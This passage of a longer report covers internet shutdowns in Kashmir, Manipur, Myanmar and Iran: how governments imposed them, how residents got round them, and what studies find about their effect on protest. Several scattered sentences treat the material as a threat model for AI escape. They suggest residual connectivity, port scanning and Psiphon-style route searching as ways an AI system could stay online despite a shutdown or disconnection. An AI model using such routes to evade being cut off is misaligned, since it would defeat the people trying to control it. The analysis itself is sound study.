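### The allowlist

On 18 January 2020, eight days after the ruling, the government of Jammu and Kashmir issued an allowlist of 153 websites. Security Boulevard's *How does a government censor the internet* (2020) reports that the list applied in the ten districts of Jammu and in two of the Kashmir valley's ten. The valley's other eight districts, including Srinagar, its largest city, stayed offline. On 24 January the government extended the list to 301 sites, adding many news outlets, and the next day it allowed access to the listed sites throughout the territory, over 2G on mobile phones. It cut the connection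 again within hours, according to Scroll.in's *Kashmir* (2020). The following day was Republic Day, a national holiday on which the authorities in Kashmir routinely suspend phones and mobile data.

In court, the government's lawyer had said that it was impossible to ban some sites and leave others open, and that an attempt in 2017 had failed. An allowlist avoids part of this difficulty because the operator does not need to know the address of every social media service and every VPN that could reach it. But the approved sites then have to work using only the addresses on the list, and few modern websites can. A bank's home page may fetch its layout from one company's servers, its security check from another's and its fonts from a third's. If those addresses are missing from the list, the page may open as a jumble of text with a login button that does not work.

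In *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, Lakshané and Waghre (2020) tested the approved sites in a Chrome browser between 22 and 26 January to find how many an ordinary resident could use. They report in *Even the 301 whitelisted sites in Jammu and Kashmir are not entirely accessible* that only 126 of the 301 (42 per cent) were usable to some degree. The Tribune's *Tech analysts find loopholes in J&K's internet whitelist* quotes Waghre as saying that nearly 80 of the first 153 were not practically usable. The test measured the quality of the list, not how strictly each operator enforced it, and in practice some forbidden traffic got through.

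On 4 March 2020 the government issued new terms that kept mobile data at 2G. Press reports at the time treated the new terms as the end of the allowlist. DFRLab's *Indian government's 2G restrictions in Kashmir fail to curb online extremism* (2020) says access was still limited to the 301 sites, and the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Jammu and Kashmir, India* says the list was still in force that autumn. The press reports are more likely to be right, because people in Kashmir were openly using social media again by then. Nobody disputes the 2G limit. In March 2020, as Covid-19 arrived, a surgeon in Srinagar complained that he had spent an hour trying to download 24 megabytes of intensive-care guidelines.

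Officials kept the limit in place with one short order after another, including orders 106 and 114 of 2020, which appear in the Internet Society's log. In August 2020 they allowed 4G in two districts as a trial, and on 5 February 2021 they restored it everywhere, 18 months after the original cut. The local chamber of commerce estimated that the valley lost about $2.4 billion in the first four months.

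### Ways round

In a local shutdown, the simplest way to get online is to leave the area. Kashmiris took a train across the mountains to Banihal, a town in Jammu where internet cafés had working fixed lines. They went there to file tax returns and apply for jobs or university places, and called the train the Internet Express. Journalists gave memory sticks to passengers flying to Delhi. The government also set up a media centre in Srinagar, where hundreds of reporters queued for a handful of computers while officials watched.

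Once 2G returned, people tried VPNs, and many worked. A well-made allowlist should block a VPN because the VPN's server is not on it, which suggests that the operators' filters had gaps, perhaps because different operators built them in a hurry or because some checked only the name of the site a user asked for. Users shared the names of VPN apps that still connected and switched when one stopped working. The authorities turned to policing instead. In February 2020, the police in Srinagar opened a case against people who had used VPNs to post on social media, and soldiers checked phones for the apps. These measures can frighten a person into deleting an app, but they would not stop software running on an unattended server, which could try thousands of addresses and ports until one answered.

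If an operator has turned off data at a tower, a phone with a SIM card from elsewhere can't get data from that tower either. A roaming card works only if the operator has blocked its own customers but overlooked visitors, or if the phone is close enough to a border to use a foreign tower.

Messaging apps that pass data from phone to phone by Bluetooth work without a network operator. Many Indians downloaded them during the citizenship protests of December 2019. But each hop covers only tens of metres, so a message can cross a city only if enough people along the way are running the app, and they have to install it before the shutdown starts. In 2023 the central government blocked 14 messaging apps that it said militants in Kashmir were using, including Briar, which can work offline in this way.

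### Manipur, and the national count

Manipur is a state of about three million people on the border with Myanmar. On 3 May 2023, fighting broke out there between the Meitei, the largest ethnic group, and the Kuki-Zo, who live mostly in the hills. The state government suspended mobile data that day and broadband soon afterwards, and renewed the orders every few days.

The government restored fixed lines first, on 25 July, after a case in the state's high court. The conditions resembled those for businesses in Kashmir. Each subscriber needed a fixed internet address, which makes it easier to trace traffic to a customer, and had to promise not to share the connection over Wi-Fi, use social media or use a VPN. Most people in Manipur went online by phone, so few of them regained access. The government restored mobile data on 23 September but cut it again three days later, after photographs of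 two murdered students set off protests in Imphal, the state capital. It restored most of the network in early December. Access Now counted 212 days of disruption in all.

The government said it was stopping rumours that could lead to violence. The violence continued, and by mid-September the police had counted 175 deaths. It might have been worse with the internet on, and no comparison can rule that out. But the shutdown delayed the truth about an attack on 4 May, when a mob stripped two Kuki-Zo women and paraded them in the open. A video of the attack did not circulate widely until 19 July, and the police made their first arrest the next day.

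Manipur also had one of the few reported cases of militants trying to get round an Indian shutdown by satellite. In December 2024, security forces there seized what looked like a Starlink terminal. Starlink had no licence to operate in India, and its owner, Elon Musk, said its beams were turned off over the country. A terminal close to Myanmar might still have picked up a signal.

The number of shutdowns across India has been falling. Access Now recorded 134 in 2018, 116 in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. India's share of the world total has fallen faster. Miner, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, had counted 651 shutdowns in India since 2016, more than half of the world's. In 2025, India's share was about a fifth. Other countries have started to shut down the internet more often, especially Myanmar, which overtook India in 2024. These counts also depend on whether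 a shutdown that officials renew ten times counts as one or ten, and on how many small shutdowns nobody reports.

Local shutdowns are still routine in India. Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP protests meet internet shutdowns and pervasive surveillance* describes mobile suspensions and signal jammers around protest sites in Delhi, where demonstrators object to how the state runs competitive examinations. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between phone and tower, so it works without a mobile operator's help, but only over a small area.

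### Whether shutdowns reduce unrest

India has had so many shutdowns in so many places that researchers can compare places and days with a shutdown to those without, which they could not do for Egypt. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (a bandh is a general strike called as a protest), was the first to do this independently for any country. He matched daily records of thousands of protests in India's 36 states and union territories during 2016 with the place, timing and length of each shutdown, which he pieced together from news reports and civil society groups.

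He found that violent protest rose much more than peaceful protest during a shutdown, and that the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. In ThePrint's *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir, shutting down social media actually fuels more violence*, he says that each successive day under a blackout was more violent than usual for a protest at that stage. In a 2019 interview with HuffPost India, he put the increase in violence at roughly fourfold but warned that the exact size was hard to pin down. His explanation is that a peaceful march needs a time, a route and stewards, which are hard to arrange without phones, whereas a riot needs very little planning. People who would have marched may therefore turn to violence.

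Officials cut the internet when they expect trouble. If the police in one town foresee a riot on Tuesday and shut down the network on Monday, the data will show a riot during a shutdown even if the shutdown made no difference. Following a protest from day to day only partly solves this problem, because officials might also have good information about which protests will escalate. The study also covers a single year, and Kashmir could have had a large influence on the result, because the killing of a militant commander, Burhan Wani, in the summer of 2016 led to months of deadly clashes and shutdowns there.

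Later work supports part of it. In *A cork or a faucet*, Belenkov and Sedashov (2025) studied smaller areas over a longer period, Indian districts from 2016 to 2022. They found that a shutdown in a district predicted more protests there the next day, using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot. But they had no attendance figures, so a shutdown may have broken up one large rally into several small ones with fewer people in total. Hassanpour's count of eight separate protests in Cairo would fit that too.

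Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, however, found in data for 2016 to 2019 that the day of a shutdown did not meaningfully predict either protests or riots in Jammu and Kashmir. Shutdowns there were so frequent that they may have stopped having much effect. Together, the studies give little reason to think that shutdowns reduce the number of protests. They also provide some evidence, though weaker, that shutdowns make protests more violent.

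The Kashmir blackout of 2019 is harder to judge. Thousands gathered and clashed with security forces at Soura, in Srinagar, within days of the cut, and Rydzak told HuffPost India that protests and riots grew steadily for the first four days. No mass uprising occurred in the following months, but the government had also sent large numbers of troops into the valley, restricted movement and detained most of the region's political leaders, any of which could have kept people at home. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the blackout as a way to cut terrorists off from their commanders. Rydzak replied that small armed groups can use walkie-talkies and other radio links, and DFRLab argued in May 2020 that the later 2G limits had not curbed online extremism.

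Well-organised movements have also outlasted shutdowns. Farmers who camped around Delhi from late 2020 faced repeated cuts to mobile internet but stayed for about a year, until the government repealed the three farm laws they were protesting against. Madapathi (2024) interviewed some of the protesters in *Digital Barricades and Blackouts*.

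## Myanmar since the 2021 coup

When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, it had to make several telecoms companies, two of them foreign, switch off their networks to cut internet access. The shutdown was patchy that morning but nearly complete within a week. It has since given way to local blackouts, some of which have lasted years, in areas where the army is fighting a civil war.

An earlier junta could shut down the internet more easily in 2007. The country then had only two internet providers, both controlled by the state, according to *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar* (Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues, 2021). International Crisis Group reports that in the early 2010s President Thein Sein broke the state's telecoms monopoly, invited in foreign operators and allowed new international gateways. By the time of the coup there were four large mobile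 operators: state-owned MPT, Mytel, which the army part-owned, Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo. If Belson is right that a country with many providers takes hours to cut off, the 2021 shutdown should have been slow.

### From wire cutters to a timetable

The shutdown was slow at first. Soldiers carrying rifles and wire cutters arrived before dawn at data centres in Yangon and other cities. The Japan Times (2021) reported that they ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet and cut some wires without knowing what they were disconnecting.

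Telenor and Ooredoo began to lose connectivity at 3:30 a.m., but MPT and Mytel, the two operators closest to the state, did not go down until after 6:30. Both then lost almost all connectivity, while two smaller providers, Frontiir and YTP, stayed largely online. Of the 695 blocks of Myanmar's internet addresses in global routing tables, 376 remained, a fall of 46 per cent. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the country had no "kill switch", and that each provider received its orders, or acted on them, at a different time. Frontiir and YTP may have refused to disconnect, or perhaps no soldiers came to their offices, but the measurements can't show which.

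The percentages of ordinary connectivity in this table come from NetBlocks (2021).

| Start (local time) | What went off | Lowest level | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February, about 3 a.m. | Mobile data and some fixed lines | 50% | Partly back by noon |
| 6 February, about 10 a.m. | Nearly all connections | 14% | 28 hours |
| 15 February, 1 a.m. | Nearly all connections, at night only | 14–15% | 72 nights, usually 8 hours each |
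| 15 March | Mobile data, day and night | No separate figure | Still off in mid-May |

On 6 February connectivity fell from 54 to 16 per cent over about four hours, and NetBlocks attributed part of the drop to power cuts. OONI's *Myanmar* (2021) dates the start about an hour and a half earlier, which makes the outage nearly 30 hours long. The networks went down at slightly different times but came back almost together. From 15 February most of them switched off at exactly 1 a.m. and on again at exactly 9 a.m., though on the fourth night NetBlocks saw signs that some operators were switching off later than the army had told them to. It therefore took the junta two weeks to get several companies to switch off and on together, whereas Egypt's operators had needed about 20 minutes to shut down after nearly three years of preparation.

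Users probably did not account for the 14 per cent that remained at night. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the answers to test probes with traffic records from Kentik, a network monitoring company, and found almost no user traffic during those hours. They think routers and other equipment were answering the probes. This remaining connectivity would matter more for an AI system than it did for protesters, because any machine that answers a probe from abroad can receive data from abroad and send data back.

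The mobile data shutdown on 15 March affected far more people than the night cuts, because most people in Myanmar went online by phone. The monitoring system that had timed the earlier outages missed it, partly because mobile operators often put many phones behind one shared address, but it showed up in Kentik's traffic data. According to Reuters' *Myanmar’s internet suppression*, the junta had also shut off wireless broadband by 2 April. That left only fixed lines, which few people had.

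The night cuts stopped on 28 April, and at about the same time the authorities let banking apps work again. By mid-May Nikkei Asia was describing a "walled garden" of internet services, which is an allowlist like the one in Kashmir. Padmanabhan and colleagues think the junta allowed banking apps, and had earlier left the internet on in business hours, because it wanted to stop people organising without stopping the economy.

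### How the orders reached the companies

After the first morning of the coup, the orders came from the Ministry of Transport and Communications. Telenor's *Directive to block social media services Twitter and Instagram in Myanmar* (2021) describes one that the ministry sent to every mobile operator, international gateway and internet provider on 5 February. In its reply, Telenor doubted that the order was necessary or proportionate and said it contradicted international human rights law, but the company complied. NetBlocks recorded Twitter becoming unavailable at five other providers at about 10 p.m. and at Telenor some hours later.

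The next day the ministry told the mobile operators to shut down their data networks but keep voice calls and text messages working. It cited Myanmar's telecommunications law, the circulation of fake news, national stability and the public interest, according to Telenor's *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021).

The companies had to work out the methods themselves and sometimes made mistakes. On 5 February, a provider called Campana Mythic tried to block Twitter by announcing one of Twitter's own address prefixes, so that its customers' traffic would go nowhere. The announcement leaked to operators in Singapore and Vietnam, which passed it on, and some people outside Myanmar also lost access to Twitter. Later that month, smart televisions across the country began showing meaningless Chinese characters, and frightened viewers suspected a foreign incursion. NetBlocks traced the fault to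 a block on Google servers from which the televisions loaded their icons.

Outsiders know as much as they do about the orders because Telenor published those it received. Telenor's *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022* begins with the forced national shutdown on the day of the coup. Two days later, the authorities told Telenor to restore 3G and 4G in eight townships in the western states of Rakhine and Chin, where the elected government had cut them off. The document lists seven separate orders between 9 and 14 February to block addresses, websites or a service.

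The list stops on 14 February, when somebody made it clear to Telenor that further disclosures could have "serious people security consequences". NDTV (2021) reported that the company had employed 747 people in the country the year before. The list therefore omits the order for the night cuts, which began a few hours later. Telenor did confirm publicly in April that the authorities had ordered the mobile internet shutdown a month earlier.

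Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) attributes Telenor's departure to the junta's pressure on private operators. By then the army had taken direct control of the state-owned mobile providers, which had more than half of all subscriptions. Telenor said in September 2021 that the authorities wanted it to activate equipment for intercepting customers' communications, which could have broken European sanctions. The business changed owners on 25 March 2022 and is now called ATOM. Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group, names ATOM among the companies "integral to the set-up of a national firewall". Access Now said in a September 2026 press release that Telenor was under investigation for crimes against humanity in Myanmar.

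The army depended heavily on the telecom companies' skill but much less on their consent. Soldiers with wire cutters and frightened technicians took down about half the network, whereas engineers working to a schedule took down 85 per cent of it every night for ten weeks. Telenor could object, delay by a few hours, publish the orders and finally leave, but none of this kept the network on. Its exit probably helped the junta, because the towers stayed and Telenor was no longer there to publish the orders.

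### Local blackouts with no end date

Local shutdowns predate the coup. In June 2019, under the elected government, the same ministry ordered mobile operators to stop internet traffic in nine of Myanmar's 330 townships (administrative districts). The nine were in Rakhine and Chin, where the army was fighting an ethnic armed group. According to *Myanmar Internet Briefing Paper UPDATED*, those restrictions lasted more than a year and a half.

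The army went back to cutting off individual areas once armed resistance to the coup had spread. A national cut also hurts banks, traders and the army's own administration, whereas a cut in a rebel district mostly hurts people the army does not govern. In Sagaing, a farming region in the north-west and a centre of the resistance, the junta shut off internet, mobile and landline connections from late 2021 and restored them for a few hours every few days, according to Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns Hide Atrocities*. A cut could signal a coming attack. A watermelon farmer there told The Japan Times (2022) that it was "like my eyes and ears are closed" and that by September 2022 his area had been without internet for more than a year.

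*In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (Freeman and Aung Naing Soe, January 2026) put the number of fully or partly blocked townships at 131, which is 40 per cent of the total. Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy* similarly estimates that nearly 40 per cent of townships lose some or all of their internet every month.

These shutdowns are hard to end even when someone wants to end them. In *Deliberately forgotten*, published by Access Now in October, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year. They draw on anonymous testimony collected in Myanmar and other places between 2024 and 2026. According to CircleID's summary, *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions*, an official announcement that a shutdown is over does not necessarily mean that people can get online again. Fighting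 has damaged many of Myanmar's phone towers, so some towns would still have no signal if a ministry withdrew its order. Elsewhere the connection is intermittent or too slow to be much use. In such places, the shutdown may never have a single end date.

The shutdowns probably haven't done what the junta said they were for. In March 2021 its spokesman said it had no immediate plans to ease restrictions because people were provoking violence online. Crowds had already protested through the February blackout, and the opposition then turned into a civil war in which more than 7,000 civilians have died. The shutdowns may still have helped the army in other ways. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite research suggesting that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters cut communications quickly, and Access Now believes the local blackouts hide what soldiers do in the villages. Both are plausible, but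 nobody can say how the coup or the war would have gone without the shutdowns.

### SIM cards, loudspeakers and cables from Thailand

In the first weeks, people used foreign SIM cards, especially Thai ones, some of which connected through companies that were not carrying out the junta's orders. Human Rights Myanmar describes foreign cards as the public's only viable link to the outside in the days after the coup, until the authorities found and shut down that route too.

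VPNs helped people reach blocked sites, but only when they had an internet connection. Demand soared, and the authorities responded by giving internet providers a list of VPN addresses to block. The providers applied the blocks unevenly. In February 2021, OONI's volunteers found the websites of several VPNs unreachable, but Tor, a network that relays traffic through volunteers' computers to hide its source and destination, still worked on a number of networks. The junta also made spreading "fake news" online punishable by up to three years in prison. A cybersecurity law of January 2025 introduced a sentence of up to six months for providing a VPN without permission, a penalty aimed at suppliers more than users.

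Where there was no connection, people fell back on radio, text messages and apps that work offline. Radio can also carry information from someone with a connection to people without one. Freeman and Aung Naing Soe describe a resistance fighter in Sagaing who got a phone message in November 2025 that a fighter jet, of a type that can reach its target within minutes, had taken off. He shouted a warning into a walkie-talkie, and it came out of loudspeakers in a nearby village that had no internet.

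Criminal gangs had the best cross-border internet links. Along the Thai border, they run compounds where workers, many of them victims of trafficking, defraud people abroad over the internet. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* explains that these compounds got electricity, mobile data and cable internet from Thailand. Thailand's regulator began checking the mobile towers along the border in May 2024, and in February 2025 the Thai government cut cross-border internet access to five zones in Myanmar that housed scam compounds.

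The compounds moved to Starlink. An anti-trafficking organisation counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds around the border town of Myawaddy in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Starlink dishes were already common there by February, so some of that growth came before Thailand acted. But interviews by the Stimson Center suggest that use expanded as the ordinary connections disappeared.

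Resistance groups, aid workers and schools also depend on Starlink. Myanmar has never licensed it, so people smuggle in terminals registered in countries that have. One terminal can serve about 100 people. In Rakhine, the Arakan Army controls most townships and issues its own licences for the terminals. The resistance sometimes suspends the service too. Burma News International's *Starlink Wi-Fi temporarily suspended in Indaw Township* reports that a local resistance administration banned public use for security reasons.

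Fulcrum puts the number of people who rely on Starlink at 13 million, almost a quarter of the population. That looks high for actual users, since it would take 130,000 terminals at 100 people per terminal. The figure may be a count of everyone living in townships without ordinary internet access. Stimson Center cites an estimate that 80 of the 330 townships have no such access, and about 13 million people would live in them if Myanmar's population of 54 million were spread evenly.

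### A switch in another country

The junta can seize the Starlink terminals it finds but cannot turn them off remotely, as SpaceX, the American company that runs the service, can. Campaigners, a Thai politician and a US senator had pressed the company for months to act against the scam compounds. On 21 October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, announced that SpaceX had disabled "over 2,500 Starlink Kits in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* (2025) notes that she did not make clear when this had happened. The day before her announcement, Myanmar's government had said that it had raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and seized dozens of Starlink devices.

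The number is nearly as high as the anti-trafficking organisation's April count of connections, but that count drew on mobile phone data, so a connection in it may be a phone rather than a terminal. Some terminals at KK Park and another compound reportedly kept working. In November the US Department of Justice obtained seizure warrants for more terminals and indicated that SpaceX should disable them.

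In July 2026 SpaceX began disconnecting Starlink users in Myanmar based on how they had registered, whereas in 2025 it had chosen its targets by location. Burma News International reports that the cut-offs started on 2 July, with automated emails telling customers that they were outside their service plan or had roamed abroad for too long. Later that month, service providers estimated that SpaceX had deactivated more than 20 per cent of the active terminals in Myanmar, including many in resistance areas, according to DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* (2026). Since 17 August a terminal has worked for only 30 days in a row outside its country of registration unless the owner pays for a more expensive plan or moves the account to the country where the terminal is, but nobody can register a terminal in Myanmar.

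In July, a coalition of 255 civil society groups asked SpaceX to target the scam gangs rather than all users. Their letter described the company's internet service as a matter of life and death for nearly 800,000 students at online schools, DVB (2026) reported.

Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026) reports that rebels at the Maw Chi tungsten mine, near the Thai border, had a lookout near an airfield who sent a warning over Starlink whenever a warplane took off. On 1 September 2026 no warning came, because one of the terminals was no longer connected, and the bombs killed five people. In November, Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) reported 11 deaths in a bombing in Sagaing.

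SpaceX has not publicly explained how it chooses which terminals to disable. It has told some aid workers that it is acting against the scam centres under pressure from the US government. A State Department spokesman said the government wanted to preserve access for legitimate users. Aid organisations have heard rumours that the department keeps an allowlist, but nobody seems to know how to get on it. The cuts have continued. In late November DVB, reporting in Burmese, quoted a local Starlink dealer who had counted more than 120 terminals cut off in Rakhine since the 18th. Most had changed owners or were under travel restrictions.

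A company with this kind of control could disconnect an AI system that relied on satellite links where the local government could not, but only if somebody knew which terminals the system was using. SpaceX has struggled to identify the terminals used even in compounds that are visible from the air. Registration rules are easier to apply, and they most affect people who cannot pay to get around them. A smuggled terminal now costs up to $8,500, more than most resistance groups can afford. The scam gangs have far more money, and people in Myanmar who spoke to Fulcrum expected that the gangs had already moved to Starlink's more expensive plans or to ordinary internet lines further inland.

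## Iran from 2019 to 2025

Iran's government has spent more than a decade building a domestic network that works without foreign connections, to try to keep shutdowns from disrupting business. Egypt's 2011 shutdown eventually disconnected its stock exchange as well as protesters, and Myanmar's junta restored internet access each morning so that business could continue. Between 2019 and 2025, Iran's government ordered three major shutdowns, using a different method each time.

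### Two gateways and a domestic network

Most of Iran's international traffic passes through one state carrier, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which domestic operators depend on for their links abroad. The other international gateway belongs to the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM), which gave Iran its first internet connection in the 1990s and mainly serves universities. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring company Kentik, describes IPM's connection as technically independent of TIC's but always subject to state censorship.

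In the early 2010s the government began building the National Information Network, or NIN. According to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*, the aim was to have a domestic replacement ready for every foreign service the state blocked. Iran now has its own data centres, exchange points, search engines and messaging apps, and a video site, Aparat, as a substitute for YouTube. Banking, government services and online shopping also run on the NIN. Normally, people use both the NIN and the global internet.

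Madory and Collin Anderson mapped the NIN in 2012 from servers inside Iran. They found Iranian operators passing each other traffic for addresses that begin with 10, a range that internet standards reserve for private use. Offices and homes worldwide reuse these addresses, and routers on the public internet do not carry traffic for them. Nobody abroad can therefore open a connection to an Iranian machine that has only such an address, but other machines in Iran can reach it without a foreign link.

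The NIN also weakens a strategy that activists call "collateral freedom". They host banned news sites or VPNs on large cloud services that local businesses also need, so that a government can't block the sites or VPNs without harming the businesses. The domestic network makes this harm much easier for the state to bear, according to *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), a study by the human rights organisation Miaan Group with several network monitors and makers of anti-censorship tools.

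### November 2019: operator by operator

The first big shutdown of this period came in November 2019, after the government raised petrol prices and protests spread across the country. International traffic fell to 5 per cent of normal. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, dates the near-complete shutdown from the evening of 16 November to the morning of 21 November. Miaan Group counts six days and Madory almost two weeks. The counts probably differ because some networks came back much later than others.

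Cutting off the whole country took more than 24 hours. Mobile networks went first and other providers followed over several hours, because the authorities had told each company to disconnect itself. This was slower than Belson's rule would predict for a country with one dominant state carrier. Perhaps TIC did not yet have equipment that could block most traffic and let the rest through, so the government had to leave the work to the operators.

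The dates cast doubt on Miaan Group's claim that the operators did this by withdrawing their routes, which IODA also calls the primary method. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the share of Iran's registered IPv4 address blocks that appeared in global routing tables. The share is normally between 80 and 88 per cent, because Iran keeps some blocks in reserve or for domestic use. It was still about 85 per cent on 17 November, after the shutdown had begun. It fell to 62.3 per cent by the 20th and reached its lowest point, 54.7 per cent, on the 21st, the day the shutdown ended according to IODA. By then about 440 prefixes had disappeared, just over a third of those normally announced.

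Their measure counts an address block as announced if a route covers any part of it, so it could have missed smaller withdrawals on the first night. But their result fits Madory's account, in which some networks lost their routes and others kept theirs but had their traffic blocked. Operators probably began by discarding packets on many networks and withdrew more routes over the following days.

The NIN kept working for most people, but not reliably. Miaan Group calls its effectiveness in 2019 "inconsistent" and says that banking and government apps stayed up, while the shutdown as a whole did enormous collateral damage. Some domestic sites may have failed because, like the approved sites in Kashmir, they needed files from servers that users could no longer reach.

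The shutdown largely stopped information from leaving the country. VPNs were useless, but OONI's volunteers still submitted tests from several Iranian networks, so a few connections must have been open. IODA cites Amnesty International's view that the blackout created a "web of impunity" for human rights violations. The crackdown caused mass civilian casualties, and nobody can separate its effect on the protests from the shutdown's.

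### September 2022: mobile phones in the evening

Protests broke out again in September 2022, after Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in state custody. This time the government cut only mobile internet, usually from about 4 p.m. until midnight, when most of the protests took place. The cuts affected the three main mobile operators on about 13 consecutive days from 21 September, and again on a few days in October. Thirteen evenings of eight hours make 104 hours, close to IODA's total of around 100.

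Fixed lines stayed on but were slower and more heavily filtered. Offices with broadband could keep working, but people in a crowd could not send videos or find out where the police were. Some traffic moved from mobile networks to fixed ones, so people with broadband at home could still get news out. IODA and Miaan Group think the government chose this method to limit the economic and political damage. After these cuts, Madory and Peter Micek of Access Now argued that such curfews were likely to continue, because a less damaging shutdown is easier for a leader under pressure to order.

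Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found no fall in announced addresses in 2022 and conclude that Iran had by then replaced route withdrawal with packet discard. Their evidence for that year is weak because they took their snapshots at midnight GMT, which is 3:30 a.m. in Iran, several hours after each evening's cut had ended. IODA, which checks routes every five minutes, recorded dips during the cuts. The change of method is much clearer in 2025.

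### June 2025: routes up, traffic down

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iranian internet connectivity began to fall that morning. The communications ministry announced "temporary restrictions" the same day. According to the Internet Society's log, traffic dropped to about a quarter of its usual level on the 13th, to 12 per cent for several hours on the 17th and to about 3 per cent from 12:50 GMT on the 18th. Traffic started to return early on 21 June, about 62 hours later, and was back to normal on the 25th. Miaan Group says the drop reached about 90 per cent at the deepest stage, with between 3 and 10 per cent of international traffic surviving. It thinks most of the surviving traffic served the state's own needs and kept the National Information Network (NIN) running.

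*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports results from researchers who happened to be testing Iran's censorship at the time. They had rented a server in Iran and used it to send requests containing the names of 9,000 popular websites to their server in Germany, recording which names made the connection fail. In early June about 15 per cent did, for most kinds of request. After the attack, but before the near-total blackout, failures rose to include every connection using QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, and nearly 97 per cent of address lookups sent by one method. The researchers lost contact with the server in Iran between 13:10 and 14:00 GMT on 18 June. They believe that long-term measurements could have given warning of the shutdown, although a single server can't show what was happening on other Iranian networks.

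### How the filter worked

Suppose someone in Tehran tries to open a foreign news site. Their computer first requests the site's numerical address from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The filter intercepts the request and returns a false address, which leads to a government page instead.

If the computer already has the correct address, its traffic must still pass a second filter, which permits only DNS lookups and ordinary web traffic over HTTP or its encrypted version, HTTPS. The filter blocks VPNs, remote logins to servers and peer-to-peer connections, in which users' devices exchange data directly.

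A third filter inspects the remaining packets. HTTPS encrypts the contents of a page, but the first message of a connection usually contains the site's name in readable text. The filter checks the name against a list and breaks the connection if it finds a match. Similarly, in OONI's tests of WhatsApp during the war, many phones could reach WhatsApp's servers, but the connection stalled just after they sent that first message.

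Miaan Group places all this at one central point on the national border, where the same rules could apply to every provider. In *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, Aryapour (2025) tried to find that point by sending packets that could cross only a limited number of routers and raising the limit until the interference appeared. The interference began at the same place for every provider he tested, just beyond the Iranian gateways. The paper is a single-author preprint with some doubtful references, so it adds only a little support to Miaan Group's account.

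These three filters probably can't explain the near-total blackout by themselves. Much of this filtering was in use before the war, when it left most popular websites reachable. During the disruption, engineers at BeePass, a VPN service, tried disguising their traffic in several ways, with little effect. If the filter had been sorting traffic only by type, at least some of the disguises should have helped. It seems more likely that from 18 June the gateway discarded nearly everything except traffic to and from approved addresses, and that the filters dealt with what remained. IODA also describes an allowlist, and the code-sharing site GitHub, which Iranians used to exchange information about the shutdown, stayed reachable through an approved address.

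### How stealthy it was

Iranian networks kept announcing their prefixes throughout the shutdown. Discarded packets do not show up in BGP, so monitoring based only on routes showed almost no change in Iran. Miaan Group therefore called it a "stealth blackout".

The name overstates how secret the shutdown was. The government had announced the restrictions itself, IODA's probes showed the fall from about 12:50 GMT on 18 June, and Cloudflare and Kentik saw traffic collapse at around the same time. The government may have left the routes in place for a more practical reason. As Madory points out about the similar shutdown of January 2026, a country that withdraws its routes becomes unreachable for everyone, including the officials and companies the government wants to keep online.

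### Who stayed online

Psiphon, a free anti-censorship tool, had nearly 1.5 million Iranian users at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its usual number and roughly 1.6 per cent of Iran's 92 million people. It did better than most such tools because it can switch between many kinds of connection to look for one the state has left open. Using it takes little skill, and an AI system could search in the same way.

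Other tools worked less well, and very few people could connect to Tor after 18 June. Data use per device on Lantern, another anti-censorship tool, fell from 240 megabytes on 12 June to 10 megabytes on 20 June, enough for messages but not much video. Some users of Ceno, a browser that shares saved web pages between users' devices, could still reach the outside. Even a few such users matter because one person with a foreign connection can supply pages to others who have none. Some people also used smuggled Starlink terminals, while parliament was passing a bill that could make using one punishable by death.

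Miaan Group concludes that more Iranians got online than in 2019, and Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, write that millions kept partial access. Both claims are plausible, but the total is uncertain because the figures come from the organisations that make the circumvention tools, each organisation counts users differently, and many people probably tried several tools. People who did connect also had less access than usual. BeePass found that before the near-total blackout, its users could often reach its servers but load very little through them.

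### What the government learned

By 2025 Iran could cut off most international traffic in an afternoon, whereas in 2019 it had needed more than a day. Measurements show a less uniform shutdown than the "instant and synchronized" control Miaan Group describes. The first restrictions, on 13 June, affected some providers more than others. After the cut on 17 June, two smaller providers recovered about four and a half hours before the two biggest mobile operators. On 18 June, Cloudflare still measured a small amount of traffic until the evening, about seven hours after the main drop. Iran's central filter was slower than Egypt's 20-minute route withdrawal, but the government no longer had to rely on every company to act, and it could choose who stayed connected.

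The bigger gain was that the June shutdown caused less disruption. The National Information Network (NIN) stayed up throughout, so people could still use their banks and government services. The authorities also blocked the text messages that foreign apps send to confirm a new user's phone number, which made it hard to join WhatsApp or Signal. Many people moved to domestic messaging apps, which the government had promoted for years without much success, but those apps struggled with the sudden demand.

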